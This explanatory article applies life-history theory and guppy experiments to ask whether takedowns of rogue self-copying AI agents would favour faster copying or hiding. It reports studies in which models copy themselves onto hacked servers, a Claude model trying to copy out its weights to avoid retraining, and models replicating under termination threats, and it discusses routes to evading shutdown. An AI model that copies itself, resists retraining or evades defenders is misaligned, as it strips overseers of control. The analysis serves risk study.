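# Extrinsic mortality and the pace of life: would taking down rogue AI copies favour fast copying or hiding?

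## What do "extrinsic mortality" and "pace of life" mean, and what is a rogue AI lineage?

Life-history theory is the branch of evolutionary biology that studies how organisms spread growth, reproduction and survival over a lifetime. One of its oldest questions is how a high risk of death changes that schedule. A similar question would arise if AI agents copied themselves onto other people's computers without permission, and defenders (security teams, hosting companies, police) found and deleted the copies. If the defenders deleted copies faster, would the surviving lineages copy faster, hide better, or do neither?

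Nobody appears to have measured whether takedowns in a population of AI agents favour fast copying or hiding. Any answer has to be inferred from mathematical theory, decades of work on animals, and the record of how malware changed while people hunted it. The answer also depends on some terms that biologists use in more than one sense.

### Lineages and copies

A rogue AI lineage is a group of AI agents, linked by descent, that run and copy themselves without the permission of the people responsible for them or for the machines they use. The nearest established term is "rogue deployment". *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines this as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. That definition also covers agents that never copy themselves. The word "lineage" adds descent,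 which matters here because it allows traits to spread from agents to their copies.

A copy is one running agent that can make more running agents. A stored file, however complete, is not a copy. If somebody later starts it, a copy is born at that moment.

The blogger eggsyntax gives a harmless example in *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026). Alice has an agent, BobClaw, that runs on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents built on language models. She tells it to copy itself to a rented server. BobClaw sets up the server, transfers the small text files that define its personality (about 50 kilobytes in total), and starts a second instance. The language model can stay with the company that provides it. The second instance does not start a rogue lineage, because Alice asked for it. A rogue lineage would begin if that instance then opened servers that Alice had not agreed to.

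### Why a short life might favour early reproduction

The classic intuition is that an organism likely to die young should reproduce early. Peter Medawar (1952), in a lecture reprinted in *The Uniqueness of the Individual*, reached this idea through an example about test tubes. A laboratory owns 1,000 test tubes and breaks 10 per cent of them at random each month, replacing each loss. The tubes do not weaken with age. After some years, the stock settles at 100 tubes less than a month old, 90 in their second month, 81 in their third, and so on. Old tubes are rare only because they have faced the risk of breakage more often.

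Medawar then let the tubes reproduce at 10 per cent a month and gave them an inborn flaw that makes each one burst at a fixed age. If that age is five years, the flaw hardly matters, because fewer than one tube in 500 lasts that long. If it is one month, the flaw is catastrophic. Medawar also compared two populations. In the first, the birth rate stays at 10 per cent and the tubes never burst. In the second, the birth rate is 11 per cent and any tube that reaches two years bursts. The second population grows slightly faster, and the difference compounds over time. Counted month by month, a tube in the first population leaves one offspring on average over its life, while a tube in the second leaves 1.1 × (1 − 0.9²⁴), or about 1.01.

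Williams (1957), in *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence*, built a theory of ageing on the same idea. Williams weighted each effect of a gene by the share of expected reproduction it affects. Suppose a gene improves reproductive prospects by 10 per cent from the start of adult life, then halves them at an age when only a tenth of expected reproduction remains. Its overall effect is 1.10 × 0.95, or 1.045, so it spreads despite the damage. Selection, in Williams's phrase, is "biased in favor of youth over old age". Williams therefore predicted that species with high adult death rates should age quickly. As a rough check, active adult insects die at about 10 per cent a day, while people in very primitive conditions probably never averaged more than 10 per cent a year. The longest human lives may last about as many years as the longest insect lives last days.

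Williams was writing about ageing, but biologists apply the same reasoning to the timing of events across the whole lifespan. Pace of life means how early and how quickly an individual reproduces, relative to how long it survives. A fast-living animal matures early, has many offspring and dies young. A fast-living AI copy would start copying itself as soon as it could, while a slow-living one might first secure its access to the machine it runs on or arrange a way to pay for it.

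Medawar's comparison shows that early offspring count for more than late ones when there is some risk of death, but it does not show that a higher risk favours faster lives more strongly, because both of his populations suffer the same breakage. *Extrinsic mortality and senescence* (de Vries, Galipaud and Kokko, 2023) describes some models in which higher mortality favours faster lives, some in which it makes no difference, and some in which it favours slower ones. Later sections test which kind of model fits the removal of software.

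### The bookkeeping: l(x), m(x), r and R0

A life history is described by two functions of age. Survival, l(x), is the probability that a newborn is still alive at age x. Reproduction, m(x), is the rate at which an individual of age x produces offspring. For the test tubes, l(x) falls by a tenth each month and m(x) is constant. Real animals are not born mature, as Medawar conceded, so their m(x) is zero until they mature. Most software will have a similar delay.

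A population that keeps the same l(x) and m(x) eventually settles into a steady mix of ages and then grows exponentially. The rate of that growth is r, and the Euler–Lotka equation fixes it:

1 = ∫ e^(−rx) l(x) m(x) dx, taken over all ages from zero upwards.

The product l(x) m(x) is the number of offspring a newborn can expect to produce around age x, allowing for the chance that it dies first. In a growing population, the factor e^(−rx) gives later offspring less weight because each makes up a smaller share of a larger population. The growth rate r is the value that makes the weighted numbers of offspring, summed over all ages, equal one. If the population is shrinking, r is negative and later offspring get more weight.

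Leave out the discount and the same sum gives lifetime output:

R0 = ∫ l(x) m(x) dx.

This is the expected number of offspring over a lifetime or, for software, the expected number of copies one copy makes before somebody removes it. The lineage grows if this number is above one and shrinks if it is below one.

In a very simple rogue lineage, each copy might need two days before it can make copies of its own, then make one every two days on average, while defenders remove copies at a constant rate of 0.1 per day throughout. Survival is then l(x) = e^(−0.1x), and m(x) is zero for two days and 0.5 per day afterwards. Each copy makes about 4.1 copies on average over its lifetime. Solving the Euler–Lotka equation gives r of about 0.18 per day, so the lineage doubles in a little under four days. These numbers are invented, and the next section covers what AI agents can actually do, but the shape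 of the schedule is less arbitrary. *Generation time, life history and the substitution rate of neutral mutations* (2014) uses a similar schedule for animals, with a delay before first reproduction and constant rates of birth and death after it, and describes the constant rates as reasonably realistic for many species.

The two measures can rank two strategies in opposite orders, because R0 depends only on how many offspring a copy produces, while r also depends on how soon it produces them. Suppose a type A copy makes two copies after one day and then stops, while a type B copy makes four after three days and then stops. Type B produces twice as many offspring over its lifetime, but after six days a single A has 64 descendants in the newest generation and a single B has 16.

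Whether selection favours the highest r or the highest R0 depends on density dependence, the effect of crowding on survival or reproduction. Dańko, Burger and colleagues (2018), in *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence*, explain that r is the right measure when a population grows without constraint, and R0 when crowding reduces births or the survival of the young. A lineage spreading through plenty of unguarded machines looks like the first case, while one that has filled every machine it can reach may be closer to the second.

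### Two meanings of "extrinsic"

"Extrinsic mortality" sometimes means death from an outside cause, such as a hawk or a flood, rather than a breakdown of the body. It can also mean a risk of death that the individual's own traits do not change. Dańko, Burger and Kozłowski (2017), in *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories*, take the stricter view that the risk is independent of the organism's strategy of survival and reproduction, so the organism cannot avoid it. From here on, extrinsic mortality means a risk of death that comes from an outside cause and that the individual cannot control.

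The theory depends only on the second property. The standard models add the same extra death rate to every competing variant and then calculate which schedule of reproduction wins. If a hawk catches slow mice more often than quick ones, the extra death rate differs from mouse to mouse. Selection then favours running speed directly, whatever the effect on the timing of litters, and a model that tracks only timing leaves out what may be the most important trait.

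Most predation fails the test because an animal's traits affect its risk of being killed, even though the killer comes from outside. Williams's own evidence shows this. According to Williams, birds live longer than mammals of similar size because flight makes them less vulnerable to predation and accidents. Turtles probably owe their long lives to their shells. *The evolution of ageing*, a 2024 review, adds tree-dwelling and burrowing to these protective traits.

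Williams's comparison can still hold. Nearly every bird flies, so flight may make little difference between members of the same species, and the remaining danger could be much the same for birds that age quickly and birds that age slowly. A risk is extrinsic with respect to a particular trait. Hawks, for example, can be an extrinsic risk with respect to genes for ageing but an avoidable one with respect to genes for wings.

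Takedowns mostly fail the test as well. A defender who wiped machines at random would impose true extrinsic mortality, and so would a power cut that took down a whole data centre, but real defenders look for signs of a rogue agent. In *Personality Self-Replicators*, eggsyntax lists ways to shut down a self-copying agent: its host can close the server, the company that supplies its language model can refuse its requests, financial services can cut off its money, and security researchers can exploit flaws in its software. An agent on an ordinary host is easy to stop once somebody notices it, but one that runs an openly available model on a decentralised network could be very hard to stop. An agent's odds of being shut down therefore depend on how noticeable it is, which model it uses and where it runs.

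Removal is evadable when the risk depends on what a copy does or is like, so that some variants escape more often than others. Traits that help a copy escape may include crypsis, the biologist's word for being hard to detect. Takedown pressure is the rate at which defenders remove running copies by any means, and it may be wholly evadable, wholly extrinsic or a mixture. To tell which traits a doubled takedown rate would favour, we need to know how defenders chose their targets.

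### From organisms to software

| Biology | Rogue AI lineage | Place in the mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | A new copy starts running | Age x = 0 |
| Age at maturity | Set-up time: from a copy's creation until it can make copies itself | m(x) is zero until then |
| Fecundity | Copying rate: new running copies per unit of time | Height of m(x) after set-up |
| Death | Removal: defenders delete or disable a running copy | Lowers l(x) |
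| Inheritance | Weights, instructions, memory files or code that pass from copy to copy | Lets differences in l(x) and m(x) persist |

A copy can also stop for reasons unrelated to defenders, such as a crash or an unpaid server bill. Those losses lower l(x) in the same way but are not part of takedown pressure.

The comparison between animals and AI agents is weakest for inheritance. What an animal learns leaves its genes much the same, but an agent can write a note into its own files that the next copy will carry. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a paper on evolution in AI systems, classes learned improvements that later agents inherit as Lamarckian, after the old idea that offspring inherit what their parents acquired in life. A copy that narrowly escaped removal might record what gave it away, which a guppy cannot do for its young. This is one reason to expect software to adapt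 faster than the animal evidence suggests.

### What selection needs

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that they pass their differences on to their offspring, and that those differences cause some to reproduce more than others. Takedowns can cause this unequal reproduction, but variation and inheritance depend on how the agents copy themselves.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares several ways a language model could replicate. The simplest is to copy the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Because the copies are exact, Hintze concludes that such a lineage replicates but cannot evolve. Hintze also tested a method that allows evolution, using very small language models that each output a program to train their own offspring. Errors in the output act as mutations. In the first lineage, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies,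 and every mutation was fatal, because nearly any change to working code breaks it. Hintze then added comments, text that the models copy but never execute. One offspring changed the word "ever" to "evs." and survived, and all 20 of its own children carried the error, which shows heritable variation in a toy language model. Hintze judges that it is not yet technically or economically feasible for a large model to replicate by teaching its offspring.

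Agents like BobClaw are in between. They can pass on their personality files unchanged, but they may edit these files all the time, and any edit is a mutation that the next copy inherits.

Exact copying stops new variants from arising within a lineage, but takedowns can still sort among lineages that already differ. If ten lineages started out with different models or different instructions, takedowns can remove some kinds more thoroughly than others, even if no copy ever contains an error. This sorting can't produce a kind that wasn't there at the start, and it stops when only one kind is left.

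## How quickly can AI agents copy themselves today, and what could remove them?

A life table for AI copies would need to show how long a new copy takes to make its first copy, how often it makes more after that, what share of its attempts succeed, and how likely it is to still be running at each later age. Experiments from 2026 measured the time per copy and the success rate in the laboratory, but they didn't measure survival because nobody tried to remove the copies.

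Researchers have only recently begun to collect such numbers. In 2024 METR described a "rogue replication" threat model, which treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. That December, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reported that two AI systems had copied themselves without human help. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, objected that there were few trials and that the task was simple, requiring about 30 steps to copy a running system to another file system. The UK government's AI Security Institute then tested seven leading models on the skills needed for self-replication. The models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install themselves on it and keep their access.

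### How fast copies appear in the laboratory

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, has published the most detailed measurements of AI agents copying themselves. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told agents to take over a vulnerable server and install a working language model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. A run succeeded if the installed model answered requests. The Qwen models, which are open-weight (anyone can download their weights), copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

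| Model | What it copied | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |

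Air and colleagues quote the rates without refusals, but the last column also matters for a life table, because a copy that refuses to continue leaves no offspring. The rates were rising quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. Newer models probably succeed more often.

Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per generation. The last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

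Air and colleagues also ran many trials at each step of a chain with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The success rate fell from 19 per cent for the original to 9 per cent for its copies and 6 per cent for copies of copies. The later generations took control of their targets more often than the original did, but failed afterwards, while installing the model. The weights were the same throughout and each step used a different target, so the drop may have had more to do with the targets than with anything the copies inherited.

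A copy can use a model running on another machine. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm (malware that spreads by copying itself) around an open-weight model that fits on one graphics processor, or GPU. On machines with a GPU, the worm installed the model. On weaker machines it installed only the agent, which sent its queries to a model on another infected machine. They ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 hosts, and it spread to 20.4 hosts on average. The longest line of descent in each run averaged 5.1 generations, which works out at no more than about 33 hours per generation. The longest in any run was seven generations. Palisade's agents were faster, but Palisade had given them the address of each target, while the worm started without information about the network's layout.

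Copies on household devices would spread more slowly still. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) warn that small models may be months away from being able to spread across devices such as cheap Android TV boxes, perhaps with a doubling time of days. The doubling time is a projection, and the evidence comes from separate experiments that each covered part of the process. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each (Nolan, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, 2026). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, setting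 up one new copy would take 71 to 150 hours, according to *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. This implies roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens of work per copy.

Anthropic tested the whole cycle only on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model in the test to complete it. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), another Chinese report. But it installed a separate model with 8 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 ran on a server outside the group because the devices were too small for it, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains. The researchers had also left the devices without a login, and describe the result as an upper bound on real-world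 success.

Zhou and Freeman warn of a replicator with no central point to shut off, but the one they tested depended on a server running GLM-5.2. Switching off that server would presumably have stopped the spread. According to 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), models small enough to fit on the devices are not yet capable of completing the cycle. Zhou and Freeman give a rough estimate that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

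### How soft were the targets?

Critics of both the Anthropic and Palisade studies argued that the tests were too easy. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, pointed out that Anthropic's testing software launched the programs, which had explicit instructions to spread. In a post that Nolan quotes, Kurtzer wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, who compared many of Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly thought the work was valuable but expected much less alarming results in a company network with even moderate monitoring.

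Air and colleagues concede much of this. Each of their targets had one simple weakness and none of the usual layers of defence. Outside the laboratory, an agent would also have to find servers with suitable GPUs that it could reach and break into. They think this is probably the main bottleneck.

Carrying a large model also makes an agent easier to notice. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes up about 119 gigabytes, and Air and colleagues list large transfers, unusual GPU activity and new model servers among the signs defenders could look for. They add that all of these are routine at organisations that work with AI models, so they stand out much more on an office network than in a data centre full of GPUs.

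Guan and colleagues set a harder test in some respects. Their network mixed Linux, Windows and household-type devices with weaknesses that are common in real companies, and the worm exploited three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training ended. But they deliberately left out improvements that would have helped the worm hide.

Soft targets inflate the success rate in the life table, and better monitoring would shorten a copy's life, but neither has much effect on the time it takes to move a model and start it. The time per copy is therefore the most trustworthy of the laboratory figures, though it doesn't include the time spent searching for a target.

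### How long would a copy have to last?

The closest figure to a survival time for rogue AI copies is how long companies take to detect ordinary intrusions, for which Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days. The comparison is rough because a detected intruder must still be removed, and an AI agent might be easier or harder to notice than a human one.

Suppose that each attempt to make a copy takes time T and succeeds with probability p, that a copy makes one attempt after another, and that defenders remove copies at a constant rate, so that the average life is L. The chance of surviving through k attempts is e^(−kT/L). Adding up the expected successes gives a lifetime output of

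R0 = p / (e^(T/L) − 1),

which is above one when L is greater than T / ln(1 + p).

With Palisade's figures for Qwen3.6-27B, one hour per attempt and a 33 per cent success rate, the lineage grows if its copies last longer than about three and a half hours on average. If only 6 per cent of attempts succeed, as in the third generation of the longer trials, the copies need to last about 17 hours. On the TV boxes, an attempt takes 71 to 150 hours. Nobody has measured the success rate there, but small models in another of Anthropic's tests set up a model 45 to 84 per cent of the time. With those figures, copies would have to last 5 to 17 days on average.

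If copies lasted 10 days on average, each TV-box copy would make between 0.5 and 2.4 others, so the lineage could shrink or grow. Each GPU copy would make about 79 at the 33 per cent success rate. The real number would be far lower because suitable machines would run out, but human defenders working at their usual speed probably would not be what limited the GPU lineage. Defenders would have more time to act against the slower lineage on home devices, but they might also take longer to notice it because, as 虎嗅网 points out, owners can go years without checking some of these devices.

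### Agents that carry their weights and agents made of text files

Agents would probably copy themselves fastest by sending only their personality files and not the model, as BobClaw did in *Personality Self-Replicators*. According to eggsyntax, even a megabyte of these files would take about a second to send over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second. Palisade's 119 gigabytes would take more than a day over the same connection.

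| | Agent that carries its weights | Text-file agent that calls a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of what it copies | About 119 GB for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, less for smaller models | About 50 KB, plus any history or notes |
| Time per copy | 30–60 minutes on GPU servers; 71–150 hours projected on TV boxes | About a second to transfer the files; nobody has published a figure for the whole process |
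| Cost of running a copy | About $1–8 an hour for rented GPUs; nothing if the machine is stolen | Little or nothing for the server, but model calls cost money |
| Who could remove it | Hosts, device owners and network operators | The same people, plus model providers and payment companies |

A text-file agent therefore needs few resources to copy itself, but it depends on more outsiders to keep running. Hosting companies can shut down any server they identify, usually removing one copy at a time. But the agent is hard to notice because, as eggsyntax points out, it looks like any other web application that calls a language model.

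A model provider that learns to recognise a lineage's requests can cut off every copy that uses its models on the same day. This would be a sweep, a coordinated removal of many copies at once rather than steady removal one by one. In the comments on *Personality Self-Replicators*, eggsyntax calls the few companies whose models can sustain such agents "a very powerful point of intervention". Providers have this power only while openly available models remain worse than theirs at long tasks. Once an agent can run on a model that anyone can host, there may be no company that can cut it off.

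Payment companies can easily block a card, but eggsyntax expects most of these agents to use cryptocurrency and is unsure how hard it would be to shut down a token. Cutting off money would also probably take time to work, because a copy that has already paid for its server and model calls can run until its credit runs out. In the life table, this would look like a death rate that rises with age. Cutting off money would not stop a copy on a stolen machine, because it has no bills to pay.

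Network operators and content delivery companies could filter traffic from either kind of agent. A single flaw in the framework that runs the agents could let security researchers disable every copy that has the flaw. Guan and colleagues' worm had a similar weakness on a smaller scale. Its agents on weak devices relied on infected machines with GPUs, so cleaning one of those machines could at least interrupt several other copies, even though no single machine controlled the worm.

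### What varies, and what do copies inherit?

Copies of the weights are exact, so any new differences must come from the instructions, notes and software around the model. In Palisade's chain across three continents, each copy passed on the original instruction. The copies differed in small ways, such as where their files were and how they started up, but Air and colleagues do not report that descendants inherited these differences.

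Air and colleagues tried 22 versions of the instruction and found that the Qwen models refused inconsistently, and that their refusals depended partly on how the prompt described the task. If two lineages had the same weights but different instructions, the one whose copies refused less often would grow faster.

Anthropic's study contains the clearest measurement of how something inherited can change reproduction. When small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones, Nolan reports. This inherited learning did not require selection, since the notes could improve without any copy being removed. But if defenders remove a copy before it passes on its notes, whatever it learned is lost.

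Text-file agents vary more because they can edit their own files, and *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that they can change freely and still work. In Hintze's experiment, by contrast, nearly every change to the working code was fatal. Text-file agents can also split and combine, because there are no firm boundaries between "species". But easy change can also weaken selection, because if every copy keeps rewriting its files, a useful trait may disappear within a few generations, before it can spread.

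One reader of the same post expected these agents to be "very r-selected", biologists' term for organisms that breed fast and fill any open space. In reply, eggsyntax thought that slower strategies might also find a place, perhaps later on, but was unsure whether such lineages would succeed at all. Many lineages die out, and much would depend on how well the agents hid from model providers and how the average mutant compared with its parent. Nobody has measured either factor. The largest population in these experiments occupied about 20 machines and came from a single starting program, which leaves very little variation for selection to act on.

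### Three ways the pace could change

If takedowns made a lineage copy faster or slower, selection would be only one possible reason. Selection changes how common each kind of copy is, for example by making fast copies more common, while each copy behaves as it did before. This takes generations, and ten generations would take about nine hours at the speed of Palisade's chain and one to two months on TV boxes.

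A copy might also change its behaviour within its own lifetime when it detects danger, which biologists call plasticity. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a Shanghai AI Laboratory report covering 13 models, added a scenario that tests self-replication under persistent threats of termination. This is closer to takedown pressure than anything in the Palisade or Anthropic studies, because the scenario includes a danger that the agent has to respond to.

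Earlier experiments suggest that models respond to threats. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a computing cluster. They also cite work by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. These experiments measured whether a model tries to copy itself, not how soon or how often, and the threat in the Claude experiment was retraining. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests. So there is some evidence that a threat can lead a model to try to copy itself, but none yet that repeated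 takedowns would make copying faster.

An agent might also redesign its copies. One commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* expects agents to work out which changes would help them operate better and then launch copies with those changes. If an agent made such a change in response to danger, its copies would inherit it.

People can redesign agents as well. Air and colleagues argue that criminals and state-aligned groups have reasons to release self-copying agents, and every model that copied itself in the Palisade tests is publicly available. Even if defenders removed every copy of one version, its makers could study what had gone wrong and release another with a different copying schedule. The makers might not want the fastest-growing lineage, since a thief or a spy may prefer a few copies that last.

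Investigators would struggle to tell these explanations apart using only a count of copies before and after a takedown. They would need to follow individual lineages. If fast copies already existed and became a larger share, selection could explain the change. If the same running copies sped up after the takedown, they were adjusting to the danger. If a faster version appeared suddenly with no parent among the earlier copies, somebody probably wrote it.

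## What did the Trinidadian guppy experiments show?

The best-known evidence that the risk of death can change the pace of life comes from guppies, small freshwater fish that live in the mountain streams of northern Trinidad. Biologists compared guppies that lived among dangerous predators with guppies that did not. They then moved some guppies from dangerous water to safer water and studied whether their descendants changed.

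The guppies changed much faster than most biologists expected, but it was harder to work out why. The first explanation was that predators killed mainly adults, so selection favoured breeding early. That explanation became doubtful when researchers measured which guppies were dying.

### Above and below the waterfalls

Rapids and waterfalls divide the rivers of Trinidad's Northern Range, and most large fish cannot get past them. Below the falls, guppies live with the pike cichlid and several other predators, some of which prefer large, mature guppies. Above the falls, guppies usually share the water only with a killifish, *Rivulus hartii*, which has a varied diet and occasionally eats guppies. Biologists call these high-predation and low-predation sites. The same arrangement recurs in many rivers, and genetic evidence suggests that guppies adapted to it separately in different rivers, so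 the differences between the two kinds of guppy are unlikely to be an accident of ancestry.

David Reznick learned of these streams in October 1977, at a seminar by John Endler, who was studying how predators shape the colours of male guppies. Reznick was a graduate student working on a similar problem in mosquitofish. As he told Hari Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Reznick et al. 1990*, he concluded from the talk that adult guppies faced much more danger at some sites than others. According to life-history theory, where adults are likely to be killed, selection should favour fish that mature early and put more into reproduction.

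Reznick and Endler's first comparison, published in 1982, fitted the prediction. Reznick, Shaw and colleagues (1997) summarise the pattern in *Evaluation of the Rate of Evolution in Natural Populations of Guppies*: high-predation guppies mature younger and smaller than low-predation guppies, have litters more often and put more of their resources into each litter. Their litters contain more young, but smaller ones.

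In a later experiment, Reznick's group kept females from high- and low-predation sites on the same generous diet until they died. Females from a high-predation site on the Oropuche river averaged 28 litters and 545 young over their lives, or about 20 young per litter. Those from a low-predation site averaged 17 litters and 218 young, or about 13 per litter. The gap was wider on the Yarra river, where high-predation females averaged 608 young and low-predation females 205.

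Breeding at this rate has disadvantages for both mother and young. Late in pregnancy, a high-predation female is more swollen than a low-predation one and loses more of her speed and range, according to *Heterochrony in the evolution of Trinidadian guppy offspring size*. Yet speed matters most in high-predation streams. Low-predation females have fewer young, but these are larger and more mature at birth, which makes them better at feeding.

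Wild fish can differ because of their environment rather than their genes. A well-fed guppy matures earlier than a hungry one, and a mother's condition can affect her young. Reznick therefore measured the grandchildren of wild fish. He brought wild females to California and gave each her own aquarium, where she produced several litters from stored sperm. He separated the young males and females before they matured, then crossed unrelated families so that every wild female contributed equally to the next generation. The fish he measured and their mothers had lived only in the laboratory. If high-predation and low-predation fish still differed after two generations in identical tanks, the difference was almost certainly genetic.

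### Moving guppies to safer water

Comparing sites can't show that predators caused the differences, because the sites differ in other ways. Trees often shade the upstream water, for example, and it tends to contain less food. To test the effect of predators, researchers had to change which predators the guppies lived with.

Endler had already started such a test in 1976. He took guppies from a high-predation stretch of the Aripo river and released them above a waterfall, in a tributary with killifish but no guppies. When Reznick applied for funding in 1980, colleagues told him they hoped he would live long enough to see something happen. He set up a second introduction on the El Cedro river in 1981. In both experiments, the guppies below the waterfall were the control.

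Reznick, Heather Bryga and Endler published the Aripo results in 1990, after 11 years. The table gives the averages for laboratory-reared grandchildren of fish from both rivers, with the control population first and the transplanted population second.

| Trait | Aripo, 11 years (18.1 generations) | El Cedro, 4 years (6.9 generations) | El Cedro, 7.5 years (12.7 generations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male age at maturity (days) | 48.6 → 58.2 | 60.6 → 72.7 | 47.3 → 52.5 |
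| Male size at maturity (mg) | 67.5 → 76.1 | 56.0 → 62.4 | 71.5 → 74.4 |
| Female age at first litter (days) | 85.6 → 93.5 | 94.1 → 95.5 (not significant) | 75.8 → 80.4 (borderline) |
| Female size at first litter (mg) | 162.3 → 189.2 | 116.5 → 118.9 (not significant) | 141.8 → 152.1 |

In the Aripo, the descendants of the transplanted fish matured later and at a larger size. The females also had fewer, larger young per litter and put a smaller share of their food into reproduction early in life. After 11 years, the population resembled guppies that had always lived above waterfalls.

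The El Cedro results are more mixed. Males changed within four years, but females did not. After seven and a half years, females were larger at their first litter, and the difference in their age fell just short of the usual standard for significance. But in another test after nine years, the transplanted females were no larger than the controls and only about two days older at their first litter, while the males still matured ten days later. The evidence for slower males is therefore strong in both rivers, while the evidence for slower females rests mainly on the Aripo. (The El Cedro controls matured much earlier in the 7.5-year test than in the four-year one because the researchers fed them more, so the columns shouldn't be compared with each other.)

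The samples were also fairly small. The 1990 paper left out their sizes, which Reznick told Sridhar he found "very embarrassing". The 1997 paper lists them as 24 males and 22 females from the transplanted Aripo population, and 30 males and 29 females from the control.

Other work supports the main result. *Predator-induced Contemporary Evolution, Phenotypic Plasticity, and the Evolution of Reaction Norms* (2017) describes another case in which guppies were moved from high to low predation and showed inherited changes after nine years, or 13 to 27 generations. *Metabolic rate evolves rapidly and in parallel with the pace of life* reports that the rate at which guppies use energy evolved alongside their life histories, including in the El Cedro introduction.

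### How fast was this?

Biologists measure rates of evolution in darwins, where one darwin is a change of one unit in the natural logarithm of a trait per million years. In the Aripo, male age at maturity rose from 48.6 to 58.2 days in 11 years. The natural logarithm of 58.2/48.6 is 0.18, and dividing by 11 gives 0.0164 per year, or about 16,400 darwins.

Across all the traits, Reznick and colleagues calculated rates of evolution of 3,700 to 45,000 darwins. Selective breeding in laboratories has produced rates of 12,000 to 200,000. Average rates in the fossil record are between 0.7 and 3.7, so the guppies appear to have evolved at least a thousand times faster. The lowest guppy rate comes from a change in females that was too small to distinguish from zero, but leaving it out barely affects the comparison.

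The gap is partly an effect of averaging. Fossil rates cover long periods in which a species may have stopped changing or changed back, while the guppy rates cover a few years just after a sudden change. Even among the guppies, males in the El Cedro appear to have reached their new age at maturity within four years and then stopped changing.

Generations are a better unit for comparing fish with software. Male age at maturity rose by about 1 per cent per generation in the Aripo and 2.6 per cent in the first four years in the El Cedro. AI copies can have far shorter generations than guppies, but this speeds up evolution only if the copies, like the guppies, have many inherited differences for selection to work on.

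The difference between the sexes shows how much inherited variation affects the pace of evolution. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited differences. For male age at maturity it was 0.89 in the Aripo and 0.59 in the El Cedro, while 0.1 to 0.2 is more usual for traits of this kind. For females it was only 0.08 in the Aripo and 0.45 in the El Cedro. Selection on age at maturity in the Aripo was stronger in females than in males, but females changed more slowly because they had less inherited variation. A lineage of exact copies would be an extreme case, with no inherited variation for selection to act on.

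### Which guppies did the predators kill?

The introductions showed that guppies evolve when they are moved away from predators, but not how many guppies the predators killed, or at what age. Reznick had relied on laboratory experiments and the stomach contents of wild predators, which suggested that cichlids below the falls ate mostly adults, while killifish above the falls ate mostly juveniles. If so, in theory, a guppy below the falls that put off breeding would probably not live to breed later.

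Between 1986 and 1990, Reznick's team tested this at seven high-predation and seven low-predation sites in three rivers. They marked wild guppies with dots of diluted latex paint, released them and counted how many they could catch again. The method depends on catching nearly every surviving fish, because a fish that hid or swam away would be counted as dead. At a conference, J. D. Lebreton, a founder of the modern statistics for such studies, said he didn't believe Reznick could do this. Reznick delayed publication to run extra experiments, which showed that he could catch nearly all the survivors.

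The results appeared in 1996. As expected, guppies died faster where there were more predators. Reznick, Bassar and colleagues (2019), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedbacks Predict the Time Course of Rapid Life-History Evolution*, give the survival rates over 30 days:

| | Low predation | High predation |
|---|---|---|
| Adult females | 78% | 57% |
| Males | 54% | 25% |

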